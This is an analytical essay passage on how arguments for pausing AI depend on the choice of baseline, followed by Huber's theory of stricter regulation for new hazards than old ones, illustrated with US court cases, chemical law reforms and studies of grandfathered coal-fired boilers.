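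**No baseline has priority.** Bostrom takes this approach and compares whole courses of action. Carlsmith does the same when he weighs the danger of developing AI faster than researchers can make it safe against the dangers of restraint, such as concentrating power in a few hands or losing ground to authoritarian states. He concludes that governments should at least build the means to stop. One contributor to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* uses the same method but reaches the opposite conclusion, that moving fast is not safe but a pause would be worse because it would not last and would create destructive incentives.

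Neither scaling nor halting is risky by default in this comparison, which is fair to both sides but leaves the judge with more to estimate. Without usable estimates, the comparison gives no answer and the judge needs another rule. The answer can also depend on which options are compared. A judge who compares only permanent scaling with a permanent halt will overlook a two-year pause.

| Baseline | People who argue from it | Act that looks risky | Main weakness |
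|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | Barnett | Any halt that slows the trend | Its users often leave out the trend's dangers |
| Capability stays frozen | PauseAI | Continued scaling | The rest of the world keeps changing |
| Present law continues | Hodak | A compulsory halt | Legal permission is poor evidence of safety |
| Nobody faces superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Building superintelligence | Nobody can say exactly where it begins |
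| No baseline has priority | Carlsmith, Bostrom | Neither, until someone compares them | It requires estimates for every course |

### Barnett's comparison with electricity

A good argument about halting AI should hold whether we treat continued scaling or a halt as the baseline. If it holds under only one, its conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

In a March 2026 essay, Barnett answers campaigners who say they support technology and growth in general, except for AI. He thinks this position will become less credible as AI makes up more of the economy. Simple growth models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast. AI would then produce nearly all new technology, so stopping AI would mean stopping almost everything else. He compares a pause today to pausing electricity in 1880, when it was one technology among many but most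 later ones would depend on it.

Barnett measures a halt against the current trend, which makes the loss from halting enormous. If the baseline is instead the world frozen as it is now, a halt causes no loss, just as people in 1880 would have been no poorer than before if electricity had stayed as it was. But the choice of baseline doesn't change which option is better, so if Barnett is right about growth and the danger is small enough, continued scaling is better under both.

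The comparison with electricity does not help with that second condition. Nobody in 1880 had good reason to think that larger generators might kill everyone, so a judge can learn little from electricity's success about how much risk to accept from AI. The comparison also fits some halts better than others. Hendrycks would let companies keep selling their existing models, which is more like forbidding larger power stations than switching off the current.

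How much such a halt would slow economic growth is also uncertain. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one reader predicted that the economy would grow by well over 5 per cent a year even if AI stayed at its 2027 level, because engineers would keep putting existing AI into robots. Another objected that many plans for a pause rely on limiting the supply of chips, which robots also need for training.

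Barnett also denies that AI's risks are unique. He argues that farming must have threatened everything hunter-gatherers valued, and war, slavery and displacement did wipe out whole cultures. Humanity continued, and he thinks valuable life could continue in digital form even if AI replaced the human species, although he expects humans and AI to coexist peacefully. This part of his case depends less on the baseline than on whose losses count. Someone who gives full weight to people now alive can accept his history and reply that farming was a catastrophe for the hunter-gatherers who died.

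### Grace and Dickens on pausing as soon as possible

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, wants a pause as soon as possible. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding stopping AI too much, since most bad regulation would merely slow AI down by accident. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again.

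The person in this analogy is already burning, so Grace's baseline is also a trend, but one that leads to disaster, and she presents a halt as a rescue. Her argument also works if the baseline is the frozen state, where continued scaling starts the fire, and it works with no privileged baseline if the danger is large and the halt temporary. Someone who uses present law as the baseline will point out that a compulsory halt requires new state powers, but Grace can reply that the stakes justify them. Her conclusion depends on two factual claims, that the danger is large and that development would restart once it was safe, rather than on the choice of baseline.

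Critics have some evidence against the second of these. The economist Robin Hanson argues that attempts to slow large changes have usually blocked them indefinitely. Barnett's earlier essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany, which imposed a moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The government meant it to be temporary, but Germany went on to close all its reactors. Wolajacy describes how a pause could also become permanent for economic reasons. If investors leave during the pause, developers may not be able to raise the money to start again.

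AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out that about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective because heavy regulation had not driven the best medical research out of the West. This gives some reason to think a halt could work, but it weakens Grace's claim that a halt would be short, because it shows that strict controls can last for decades. The same article observes that regulators have made human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, almost impossible to run.

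Grace has also argued against waiting for a better moment to pause. Nobody can stop an industry immediately, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will stop it too late. She thinks a first pause would make a second easier, because officials would already have a way to carry one out and the public would know that stopping is possible. A reader objected that the pandemic may have had the opposite effect, since many people who lived through lockdowns came to oppose them. Whether one pause makes another more likely would then depend on whether people thought the first was worthwhile.

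Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, compares pausing now with pausing when AI can do most jobs as well as a skilled person. Supporters of the later date say that AI is not catastrophically dangerous until then and that human-level systems could help with safety research. Dickens gives several reasons why they might find it impossible to stop:

- Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard against a pause.
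- AI able to speed up safety research could speed up capability research even more, because progress in capability is easier to measure.
- If one person with an AI system could do the work of a research team, inspectors would struggle to find secret projects.
- An economy full of such systems might be so different that plans made today would no longer work.

But he also argues that the public already dislikes AI, and if AI takes people's jobs, voters' anger might outweigh the companies' interest in continuing.

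Dickens compares an earlier halt with a later one, so changing the baseline for both does not change his answer. A different forecast might, because all his reasons assume that AI will keep improving until it reaches human level. If progress were about to stall, waiting would do little harm and would give officials time to design a better pause. His argument also does not establish that either halt is better than none. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible can agree that pausing later would be harder and still conclude that a pause is unnecessary at any date.

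### Hanson on the risks of regulating a pause

Hanson compares whole courses of action by asking what rules a lasting pause would require and what those rules would turn into. The number of countries and companies that can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI is rising fast, so effective control would have to cover much of the world. Because "AI" is a loose term, the rules could spread to activities they were never meant to restrict. Hanson also sees little reason to expect dramatic gains soon in people's ability to control AI, so a pause might end with developers no better prepared than when it began.

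These objections do not depend on treating continued scaling as normal, because an oppressive world regulator would be a new harm compared with the present state, the present trend or present law. In this respect Hanson's argument is stronger than Barnett's, which is mainly that a halt would take away future growth.

Hanson's argument still depends on his estimate of the danger. In replies to readers in 2026, he said that the chance of AI soon killing all humans is low, and that a successful AI civilisation would have high value even with no humans in it. Someone who rejects either judgement could accept everything he says about regulators and still prefer a pause. One reader asked why centuries of stifling bureaucracy would be worse than the collapse of civilisation. Another disputed that a pause would achieve little, estimating that nearly half the risk comes from careless mistakes by companies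 in a hurry. If so, developers could use a pause to apply existing safety methods, even if no one discovered better ones.

Campaigners for a pause acknowledge many of the same dangers. PauseAI lists a halt that lasts too long, secret development, and a political compromise worse than no pause. It proposes a treaty, economic sanctions against countries that break it and, in extreme cases, military action. Hanson's objection is strongest against this kind of halt, because a treaty that armed states enforce for decades could do a great deal of harm if it went wrong. The objection hardly applies to OpenAI's halt in September 2026, which involved one company, lasted 11 days and needed no policing.

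## Recognising stricter treatment of new hazards in law

After choosing a baseline, a judge still has to decide how much proof of safety or danger to demand. American legislators have often demanded far more proof from people introducing something new than from people already running something old. Peter Huber argued in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) that Congress did this systematically, mainly through its choice of procedure, and that this increased the overall danger.

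### Standard setting for old hazards, screening for new ones

Congress regulates hazards either to reduce dangers that people already live with, such as car crashes, or to keep out dangers that have not yet arrived. Huber noticed that Congress usually gives agencies a different procedure for each purpose.

Regulators usually control old hazards by standard setting and new ones by screening. Under standard setting, a factory owner may carry on until an agency such as the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) shows that conditions are unacceptably hazardous and orders a change. Under screening, a company may not sell a new food additive until it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the additive is acceptably safe. A law that made AI developers prove a system safe before training it would also be screening.

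The same split appears in several industries. In 1983 the government set standards for coal-fired power stations but required a licence to operate a new nuclear plant. It set standards for cars but screened aircraft. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was supposed to screen new chemicals but only set standards for old ones.

Huber found the split inside single agencies too. The FDA treated natural foods most leniently and new additives most strictly. Substances "generally recognized as safe", a status based on the FDA's poll of scientists in the late 1950s, fell in between. Some laws mixed the two procedures, but which one applied still tended to depend on the hazard's age. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, large new sources of pollution needed individual approval, while old ones only had to meet general standards.

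The choice of procedure makes four differences.

| | Standard setting | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Who must start the process | The agency | The company |
| Who must prove what | The agency must prove unacceptable hazard | The company must prove acceptable safety |
| Who pays for information and delay | The agency pays for research, and delay saves the company money | The company pays for tests, and delay costs it sales |
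| Whether cost may count | The law usually limits the costs that an agency may impose | The law rarely tells the agency to consider cost |

Because of the first difference, a workplace danger continues if OSHA does nothing, while a product stays off the market if the FDA does not act on its application.

### The burden of proof: benzene

Benzene, a chemical found in petrol and solvents, causes leukaemia at high exposures. From 1971 OSHA limited it in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm), and in 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm. OSHA had studies of heavily exposed workers, including Turkish shoemakers who breathed 150 to 650 ppm, but an appeals court found no direct evidence of leukaemia at 10 ppm. OSHA reasoned that no level of a cancer-causing chemical should count as safe until proved safe, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could meet.

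In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four justices concluded that "safe" does not mean free of risk, that OSHA had to find a significant risk under the existing limit before tightening it, and that it could not require industry to prove that a safe level existed. William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on the separate ground that Congress had given OSHA too much of its lawmaking power.

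In Huber's view, OSHA had tried to act as a screening agency and the Supreme Court had stopped it. The FDA could have followed the same policy without difficulty, because it can refuse an additive on the ground that the company has not proved it safe, without having to show that it is dangerous. When nobody knows whether a substance is dangerous, a screening agency can therefore win in court where a standard-setting agency would lose.

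The ruling left OSHA more room than Huber's account suggests. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the agency need not wait for deaths or reach scientific certainty, and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He thought a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour. In 1987 OSHA made the finding the justices had asked for and set the limit at 1 ppm again, nine years later than it would have without the burden of proof.

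In another case, according to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing, medical experts agreed in the 1980s that the dust in cottonseed oil mills was more than a nuisance and had some biological activity, and all of them recommended medical checks for the workers. The Labor Department still found too little evidence that the workers faced a significant risk that a lower exposure limit would substantially reduce. The same uncertainty would have counted against the mills if they had been a new industry applying for a licence.

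### Who pays for information and delay

A pesticide maker might have to spend $20 million on the tests needed for a licence. Huber pointed out that if it expected to make only $19 million from selling the pesticide, it would never apply, even if the pesticide were completely safe. The public would lose a safe product without any official having refused it.

The expense of approval also favours big products. Approval for one 1,000-megawatt nuclear plant costs less than approval for two 500-megawatt plants, so companies build larger plants. A pesticide that kills many kinds of insect earns back its testing costs more easily than one that kills a single pest. Standard setting instead favours small sources, because an agency with limited staff goes after the largest ones and tends to overlook the small ones.

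Delay also hurts companies seeking a licence but benefits owners of old factories. A company waiting for a licence earns nothing on its research while its patents run down. A factory owner avoids the cost of compliance until the agency acts, and so has good reason to hire lawyers to prolong the process.

### Whether cost may count: cotton dust

Workers who breathe cotton dust can develop byssinosis, a lung disease that at its worst is disabling and irreversible. In 1978 OSHA limited the dust to 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air in yarn making, with looser limits elsewhere in the industry, and estimated the total cost at $656.5 million. Textile companies argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the standard's costs and benefits.

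In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the companies' argument that OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits. The statute required OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible", and the justices read "feasible" as capable of being done. They reasoned that Congress had already put workers' health ahead of every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

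Huber pointed out that a rule threatening the whole industry would not be "feasible", so the law protected an old industry from ruin even if its workers kept getting ill. He wrote that the approved limit would leave 15 per cent of textile workers with byssinosis because anything stricter would cost too much. The decision itself gives a figure of 13 per cent of yarn workers, counting even the mildest grade of the disease. It also records that OSHA rejected the unions' proposed limit of 100 micrograms because it judged that the industry lacked the technology to meet it. Cost was therefore not the reason for that refusal, but economic feasibility was still one of the limits on what OSHA could order.

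Applicants for a nuclear licence had no such protection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not have to consider the economic loss when it withheld a licence from the Diablo Canyon plant in California, and Huber thought the law quite possibly barred it from considering it. When a screening agency had to weigh costs and benefits, the applicant usually had to prove both, so uncertainty about either still counted against the new product.

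### The gap between the two tests

Many things are neither "acceptably safe" nor "unacceptably hazardous". Suppose a licensing law admits a new chemical only if it kills fewer than 1 in a million exposed people a year, and a workplace law restricts an existing chemical only if it kills more than 100 in a million. A chemical that kills 20 in a million could not be sold if it were new, but could stay in use if it were already on the market.

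Uncertainty widens the gap. Suppose researchers can say only that the chemical kills between 0 and 500 people in a million. A company cannot prove that the figure is below 1, and an agency cannot prove that it is above 100, so whichever has the burden of proof loses, even though the chemical and the evidence are the same either way.

More research could narrow the range, but a company's incentive to pay for it depends on which of the two procedures applies. A licence applicant needs an answer, while the maker of an old chemical may benefit if the question stays open.

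### Why legislators draw the line at age

Huber considered three rival explanations and thought each had some truth. One is that legislators screen new hazards because they know less about them. He replied that regulators lack information even about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. Another is that people react differently to rare catastrophes and common killers, but old technologies cause rare catastrophes too. He was more impressed by the economist Robert Crandall's view that politicians from the older industrial north had used strict rules for new plants against the growing south and west.

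Huber's own explanation was that legislators believe excluding a new hazard costs less than reducing an old one. Cleaning up an old factory costs its owner money and may take away a product that customers like, and both the owner and the customers know whom to blame. Excluding a new product means only a lost opportunity, because the company invests in something else and customers do not miss a product they never had.

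He thought this belief was plainly wrong as economics and, like Sunstein, pointed to patients who go without good drugs while regulators decide. But most of those patients do not know what they are missing. No organised group represents people who lose opportunities this way, so legislators can safely ignore the losses.

Huber based this argument on incentives and did not test it against voting records. It also has exceptions, such as the AIDS activists who protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They knew which drugs they were waiting for and already belonged to organised groups, unlike people who would benefit from a product that nobody has invented yet.

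### Comparing a new product with what it would replace

Most regulators treated a new product as adding to the dangers people already faced. Huber argued that most new products replace existing ones, so banning one may raise or lower the total danger, depending on what people use instead. Yet most statutes did not let regulators compare a new product's danger with that of the alternatives.

The sweetener saccharin was suspected of causing harm, but Congress passed a special act to keep it legal. To get FDA approval, the new sweetener aspartame had to meet an absolute standard of safety. Being safer than saccharin was not enough, and approval took ten years. The United States banned another sweetener, cyclamate, and allowed saccharin, while Canada did the opposite. Huber concluded that one of the two countries must have banned the safer product, and American law did not let the FDA find out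 which.

The FDA also banned bottles made of acrylonitrile, a plastic that leached small amounts of a carcinogen into drinks. Before plastic bottles arrived, exploding glass ones had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year. The FDA had no power to weigh one danger against the other.

Huber wanted Congress to reorganise agencies around groups of substitutes, which he called risk markets. A single agency would regulate every way of generating electricity, for example, and judge them all by roughly the same criteria. Society's reluctance to act against old hazards would then do less harm, because regulators would use those hazards as the benchmark for new ones.

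The case for this depends on how many users really switch. Suppose the old product harms 10 in a million users a year and the new one harms 2. If a share *s* of the new product's users would otherwise have used the old one, total harm falls when

*s* × 10 > 2

or when more than 20 per cent of them are switchers. If 60 per cent are, each million users of the new product means 4 fewer injuries a year. If only 10 per cent are, it means 1 more. A product can therefore be five times safer than its rival and still increase total harm, if it mostly attracts people who would have used neither.

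Huber reported two objections to comparing risks. Some critics said that risks cannot be measured, and he answered that in that case they cannot be rationally controlled either. His answer goes too far, since a government can choose sensibly without measurements, for instance by avoiding the option with the worst possible outcome. Other critics said that risks differ in kind, because a cancer, a factory accident and a rare disaster raise different concerns. Huber replied that having to consider every such distinction would paralyse an agency, and that under existing law a paralysed agency leaves old hazards in place while new ones are kept out.

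### Reasons for treating new hazards more strictly

A government can have good reasons to be stricter with new hazards, even when they are no larger than old ones. One is that prevention is often cheaper at the design stage. Suppose a filter that prevents one death over a plant's lifetime costs $2 million in a new plant but $6 million in an existing one. A government willing to spend $4 million to prevent a death should require the filter only in new plants. In the cotton industry, OSHA doubted that ventilation and similar controls would work in old weaving rooms "even with massive expenditures", but an engineer still designing a mill can plan the machines and air ducts around the dust.

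This reason fails if the extra expense keeps an older, more harmful plant running. Suppose the new plant would cause one death without the filter, and the old plant it would replace causes four. If the owner keeps the old plant because of the filter's cost, the rule leads to three more deaths. Economists have since tried to measure such effects where old plants were exempt from the rules for new ones.

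Another reason is that old hazards have a track record. Researchers can estimate the danger of driving at a given speed from a huge number of journeys. For a technology with no history, they have to list everything that might go wrong and estimate how likely each event is. For radioactive waste buried in a salt mine, the list includes rock pressure, movement along a fault, accidental drilling and a volcanic eruption. If they forget something or misjudge a probability, their estimate of the total risk will be wrong, and they may have no experience to correct it.

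A long track record justifies leniency towards an old hazard only if somebody has measured the harm. Doctors in England described the lung disease byssinosis in the 1820s, and a study of 2,000 Belgian cotton workers observed it in 1845, yet Americans did not recognise it as a distinct hazard in their own mills until the early 1960s. The law professor Mary Lyndon, introducing a symposium that followed a 1988 conference on toxic chemicals, wrote that society lacked enough information on most chemicals to tell which were harmful.

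Entrenched technology is also hard to remove, because its manufacturers, workers and loyal customers will fight a ban, as saccharin's users did successfully. The best time to refuse a product may therefore be before anyone depends on it. Some harm also cannot be undone once people have learned from the mistake.

Huber answered that regulators who act early know least about a new product's benefits. A century earlier, opponents of vaccination could hardly have foreseen that it would eradicate smallpox. Early regulation can also lead to more regulation, because people take strict rules as a sign of danger and ask for stricter ones. The entrenchment of old products also supports his remedy, because if legislators cannot remove a harmful one, a safer competitor may be the only practical way to get rid of it.

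### Gillette and Krier's reply

Whether screening is too strict depends partly on how well society would control new hazards without it. Before modern agencies, the main control was the lawsuit, because the fear of paying damages to injured people made companies careful. Huber saw faults in that system but liked that victims had to prove actual harm, so courts did not punish imaginary dangers.

In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* (1990), the law professors Gillette and Krier argued that markets and courts may do too little about large modern hazards. They were mainly answering an article in which Huber said that judges should defer to expert agencies, and they cited his earlier work on old and new hazards only in passing. They agreed with him that avoiding risk has drawbacks and that a risky technology may replace something worse.

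Huber's *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* distinguishes public risks from private ones. Public risks come from central or mass production, affect many people, often cause harm much later, and are largely beyond any individual's understanding or control. Examples are nuclear plants, mass-produced vaccines and chemical additives. Private risks, such as those of cars and wood stoves, are local and easier for individuals to control.

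A company has weak reasons to prevent a harm that is distant and unlikely. Gillette and Krier give the example of a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million in ten years, an expected loss of $1 million. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that expected loss is worth only $385,000 today, or about $150,000 if the harm is twenty years away. The manager who makes the decision may have left by then. If the damage exceeds the company's assets, the company cannot pay for all of it.

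Lawsuits correct this only if victims sue. When a company slightly injures thousands of scattered people, each has little to gain from an expensive case and may hope that somebody else will bring one. A lawyer can combine the claims, but one who expects to spend $500,000 for a quarter of the winnings needs an expected award of more than $2 million. Victims of a slow disease may be unable to prove who caused it, or may find that the time limit for suing has passed.

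Huber complained that courts had become too generous to the victims of new technologies. Gillette and Krier replied that this generosity might make up for the victims who never sue. If only one victim in five sues, for example, a company will pay for all the harm it does only if those who sue receive five times their losses. But Gillette and Krier conceded that overly generous awards and missing lawsuits may not cancel out. If courts often punish careful companies, companies have less reason to be careful, because they may expect to pay either way.

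Gillette and Krier had two further doubts about relying on agencies. Companies can organise to influence officials far more easily than scattered victims can. Agency experts also tend to measure danger by expected deaths, while the public also cares whether a risk is involuntary, irreversible or potentially catastrophic. For example, one policy might carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people scattered across the country, and another a 1-in-1,200 chance of nearly wiping out a city of 100,000. The first has the higher expected toll, about 100 deaths against 83, but they thought a rational person could still choose it because the second risks the further loss of a whole community.

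This is a good answer to Huber's dismissal of differences in kind. A comparison of coal and nuclear power that counts only average yearly deaths leaves out something people have good reason to care about. Gillette and Krier also weaken his claim that new technologies face too much control overall. If markets and lawsuits barely restrain a hazard whose effects take twenty years to appear, requiring proof of safety before sale may be the only effective restraint.

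Gillette and Krier's argument does not justify treating new risks more strictly than old ones. Air pollution from an old coal plant is also slow, widespread and hard to trace, so markets and courts will under-deter that too. The argument therefore supports stricter control of public risks of any age. It also does not remove the problem of substitutes. If refusing a new product keeps a more dangerous one in use, people are worse off, however poorly the courts would have controlled the new one. Gillette and Krier themselves say that a full assessment needs some way to compare a risk with the existing risks it might displace.

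Gillette and Krier's account of political influence could even support Huber's argument. Owners of existing plants are organised, and they gain if strict rules keep out competitors, while companies that do not yet exist cannot lobby. Gillette and Krier also accept that officials who license drugs may be too cautious, because the public blames them more for visible side effects than for lost benefits. They expect pressure from industry to reduce that caution over time.

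Neither side had measured the total effect. Huber's premise, which he repeated in *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, was that new technologies are safer on average than the ones they displace. Even if true, this does not show that any particular new technology is safer. Gillette and Krier said their model showed only that the critics of the courts had not proved their case. The best evidence they cited was a 1983 RAND Corporation study of nine large manufacturers known for safety, which found that liability law affected design decisions far more than market forces or the prospect of regulation did. The study supports their view that courts matter, but it does not show that courts provide the right amount of deterrence.

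### Changes in the law since 1983

Congress has narrowed the gap in treatment between old and new hazards in some places and widened it in others. The Toxic Substances Control Act originally left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without review. It screened new ones less strictly than Huber's description implies, because a company only had to notify the EPA 90 days before production and could go ahead if the agency did nothing.

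The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016 changed the rules for both new and old chemicals. The EPA now has to make a decision about each new chemical before production can start, so a company can no longer proceed just because the agency hasn't objected. The agency also has to work through the old chemicals in order of priority, and it can require companies to test them. It must judge whether an old chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost, and it considers cost only when choosing how to control the risk.

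Congress also dropped a requirement that the EPA choose the least burdensome restriction. An appeals court had relied partly on that requirement when it overturned most of the agency's asbestos ban in 1991. In March 2024 the EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos companies still imported.

The law now treats old chemicals more like new ones in who pays for information and whether the EPA may consider cost, and the EPA must start reviews that it could once put off. But an old chemical still normally stays on sale during its review, while a new one has to wait. The act also contains part of Huber's remedy. Before banning a use of an old chemical, the EPA must consider whether feasible alternatives that are better for health or the environment will be available. The act does not require the EPA to consider whether a new chemical would replace something worse.

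In 1984 Congress also extended drug patents to make up for some of the time companies lose during review, a reform Huber had expected. In 1996 it gave the EPA ten years to reassess the pesticide residues that older rules allowed in food.

The tobacco law of 2009 treats new products differently from old ones and also requires a comparison of substitutes. Cigarettes that were on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market, but a company generally has to prove its case to the FDA and get permission before it can sell a new product such as an e-cigarette, a test the older cigarettes don't have to meet. In deciding, the FDA must consider both whether the product will help existing users stop and whether it will lead other people to start.

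### A checklist for telling bias from justified difference

1. **Compare the procedures.** For the new hazard and the old one, ask who must start the process, who must prove what, who pays for information and delay, and whether cost may count.
2. **Compare the hazards.** Include catastrophic and irreversible harm as well as average yearly deaths. Stricter treatment of a larger hazard is not new-source bias.
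3. **Identify the substitute.** Ask what people will use if the new product is refused, and what share of its users would switch from something more dangerous.
4. **Check the cost of prevention.** If controls are cheaper in new sources, a stricter standard may be justified, unless the expense keeps worse sources in use.
5. **Check the track record.** Ask whether anyone has measured the old hazard's harm, or whether people have merely become used to it.
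6. **Ask whether the decision can be reversed.** Caution has a stronger case if society could not withdraw the new product later or repair the damage.
7. **Look at the other controls.** If markets and courts would not restrain the new hazard, ask whether they restrain the old one any better.

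## Measuring what exemptions for old sources have done

Economists have tested whether strict rules for new plants keep dirtier old ones running, and they have studied American coal-fired power stations most closely. Congress exempted existing stations from rules that applied to new ones, a practice lawyers call grandfathering.

### How New Source Review works

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited how much a large new boiler could emit per unit of heat, and owners could meet the limit by buying low-sulphur coal. In 1977 Congress added a much stricter permit programme called New Source Review. A new power-station boiler above 73 megawatts now had to emit up to 90 per cent less sulphur dioxide than its fuel would otherwise release. In practice, the owner had to install a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas.

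*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Getting a permit for a new coal boiler took another 16 months on average between 2002 and 2014.

Power-station boilers were exempt if construction had begun before 18 September 1978. An exempt boiler was supposed to lose its exemption if its owner made a change that significantly raised its emissions. According to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006), the EPA did not count "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement" as such a change, and people disagreed about what that phrase covered.

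Members of Congress expected the exemption to fade away as plants retired at about 30 years old. But more than 40 per cent of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. Court documents show that by the late 1980s some of Duke Energy's exempt plants were often or always out of service. The company rebuilt parts of the boilers, spending several times what the generating units had originally cost. Long lives alone do not show that the exemption delayed retirements, because Congress may have underestimated how long a boiler can last.

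### An owner's choice between an old plant and a new one

Suppose an old plant costs $60 million a year to run. A new one would cost $40 million a year to run and $15 million a year in loan repayments, or $55 million in total. A scrubber would add $10 million a year to the cost of the new plant and $12 million to the cost of the old one, where it is harder to fit. The old plant emits 20,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year. The new one would emit 15,000 tons without a scrubber and 1,500 with one. A milder rule, which the owner could meet by spending $3 million a year on cleaner coal, would cut the new plant's emissions to 8,000 tons.

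| Rule | Yearly cost of old plant | Yearly cost of new plant | Owner's choice | Emissions (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $60m | $55m | Replace | 15,000 |
| Scrubber on new plants only | $60m | $65m | Keep | 20,000 |
| Cleaner coal in new plants only | $60m | $58m | Replace | 8,000 |
| Scrubber on all plants | $72m | $65m | Replace | 1,500 |

Requiring scrubbers only on new plants gives the worst result, even worse than no rule, but this depends on the costs. If a scrubber cost the new plant only $4 million a year, the owner would still replace the old plant, and emissions would fall to 1,500 tons.

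The exemption can also affect how much each plant runs. Scrubbers use electricity and chemicals, so a company that owns both kinds of boiler saves money by running the exempt ones longer.

### The main study of exempt boilers

The main study of the exemption is *Still Your Grandfather’s Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 working paper. It estimates that being exempt lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, which implies that about 1.6 per cent of exempt boilers retired each year instead of 4 per cent. If both rates held for 20 years, 72 of every 100 boilers would survive with the exemption and 44 without it. The exemption also added about 1,150 running hours a year, roughly 48 days. The researchers estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year.

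The working paper covered 1,238 boilers at 429 power plants between 1985 and 2017, and 542 of the boilers retired in that time. In a simple comparison, the exempt boilers ran less and retired more often than the others, as one would expect of older and smaller machines. The effect of the exemption appeared only after the researchers adjusted for age, size, local coal quality, fuel prices, electricity demand and other pollution rules. They also compiled each state's sulphur limits, which earlier studies had left out.

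The law's varied cut-off dates helped the researchers compare exempt and covered boilers of similar age, because the rule applied to large power-station boilers from 1978 but to commercial and industrial boilers only from the 1980s. Even so, exempt boilers were generally older, and no adjustment can completely separate the effect of the exemption from the effects of age and technology. The researchers think this makes their estimates too low, because newer boilers were more efficient and should have lasted longer. But when they looked only at boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, which should have reduced this problem, the effects became smaller. They suggest that mistakes about which boilers were exempt may have blurred the results.

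To estimate the extra pollution, Bialek and colleagues used a calculation that amounts to:

extra emissions = *H* × (*e*ₒ − *e*ₙ) + *T* × *r*

where *H* is the extra hours that exempt boilers run because they retire later and run more each year, *e*ₒ and *e*ₙ are the hourly emissions of exempt and regulated boilers, *T* is the total hours that exempt boilers run, and *r* is the amount by which the exemption raises their hourly emissions. The first term covers work that exempt boilers take from cleaner ones. The second is pollution that the exemption would cause even if every boiler ran for the same hours and retired on the same date.

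By this method, about 500 exempt boilers would have emitted roughly a third less sulphur dioxide in 1998, or about 1.5 million tons less, if the rule had applied to them. In 2017 the reduction would have been only 0.5 million tons because other regulations had become stricter. The exemption's effect on running hours was no longer statistically significant after about 2010, when natural gas became cheaper and the government announced new environmental rules. The exemption also had less effect in states with strict sulphur limits of their own.

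These emission estimates assume that the country would have generated the same amount of electricity from coal with or without the exemption. If scrubbers on every plant had made coal less competitive, ending the exemption would have prevented more pollution. The damage figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The working paper had put the damage at $65 billion for 1998, 26 times the published maximum, even though it estimated smaller effects on survival and running hours. It valued every ton at the harm from one additional ton in 2011, a method the researchers warned would tend to overstate the total.

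### What happened when the EPA enforced the rule on old plants

For two decades the EPA rarely challenged upgrades to exempt plants. In November 1999 the Justice Department, acting for the agency, sued seven utility companies and the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years. It wanted the owners to install modern pollution controls or shut the plants, and asked for penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation.

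The economists James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram used this crackdown to study how owners respond when they might lose an exemption. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2006), a draft of the study, compared coal plants without scrubbers, whose owners had a great deal to lose, with plants that already had them. *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012), the published version, found that stricter enforcement reduced capital investment at the vulnerable plants, but found no discernible effect on emissions or other inputs.

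In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed replacing failing turbine blades with a design that would use less fuel and break down less often. An EPA official ruled that this would be a major modification, so the company had to limit the plant's output to its previous level. The rule meant to stop owners from prolonging the life of old plants could also discourage them from making those plants more efficient.

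The comparison measures how owners reacted between 1998 and 2002 to a greater threat of losing the exemption. It cannot show how long the plants would have lasted without the exemption, because the vulnerable plants had it at the start. Plants with scrubbers were also younger and larger, so the two groups might have invested differently even without that threat. The lack of a visible effect on emissions does not contradict the 2025 study, which compared boilers that started out exempt with boilers that did not.

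Bushnell and Wolfram also examined retirements in the 2006 draft, with mixed results. In counties that failed the federal ozone standard, where new plants faced extra requirements, old units were about three times as likely to retire as similar units elsewhere. If the exemption kept plants open, one would expect them to be less likely to retire. But units in those counties were less likely to retire if much of the rest of the state also failed the standard. Their owners would have struggled to find a cheaper site nearby for a replacement, so the old plant's exemption was worth more. Bushnell and Wolfram called this evidence suggestive, and local economic conditions could also explain some of it.

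### Studies that found little effect

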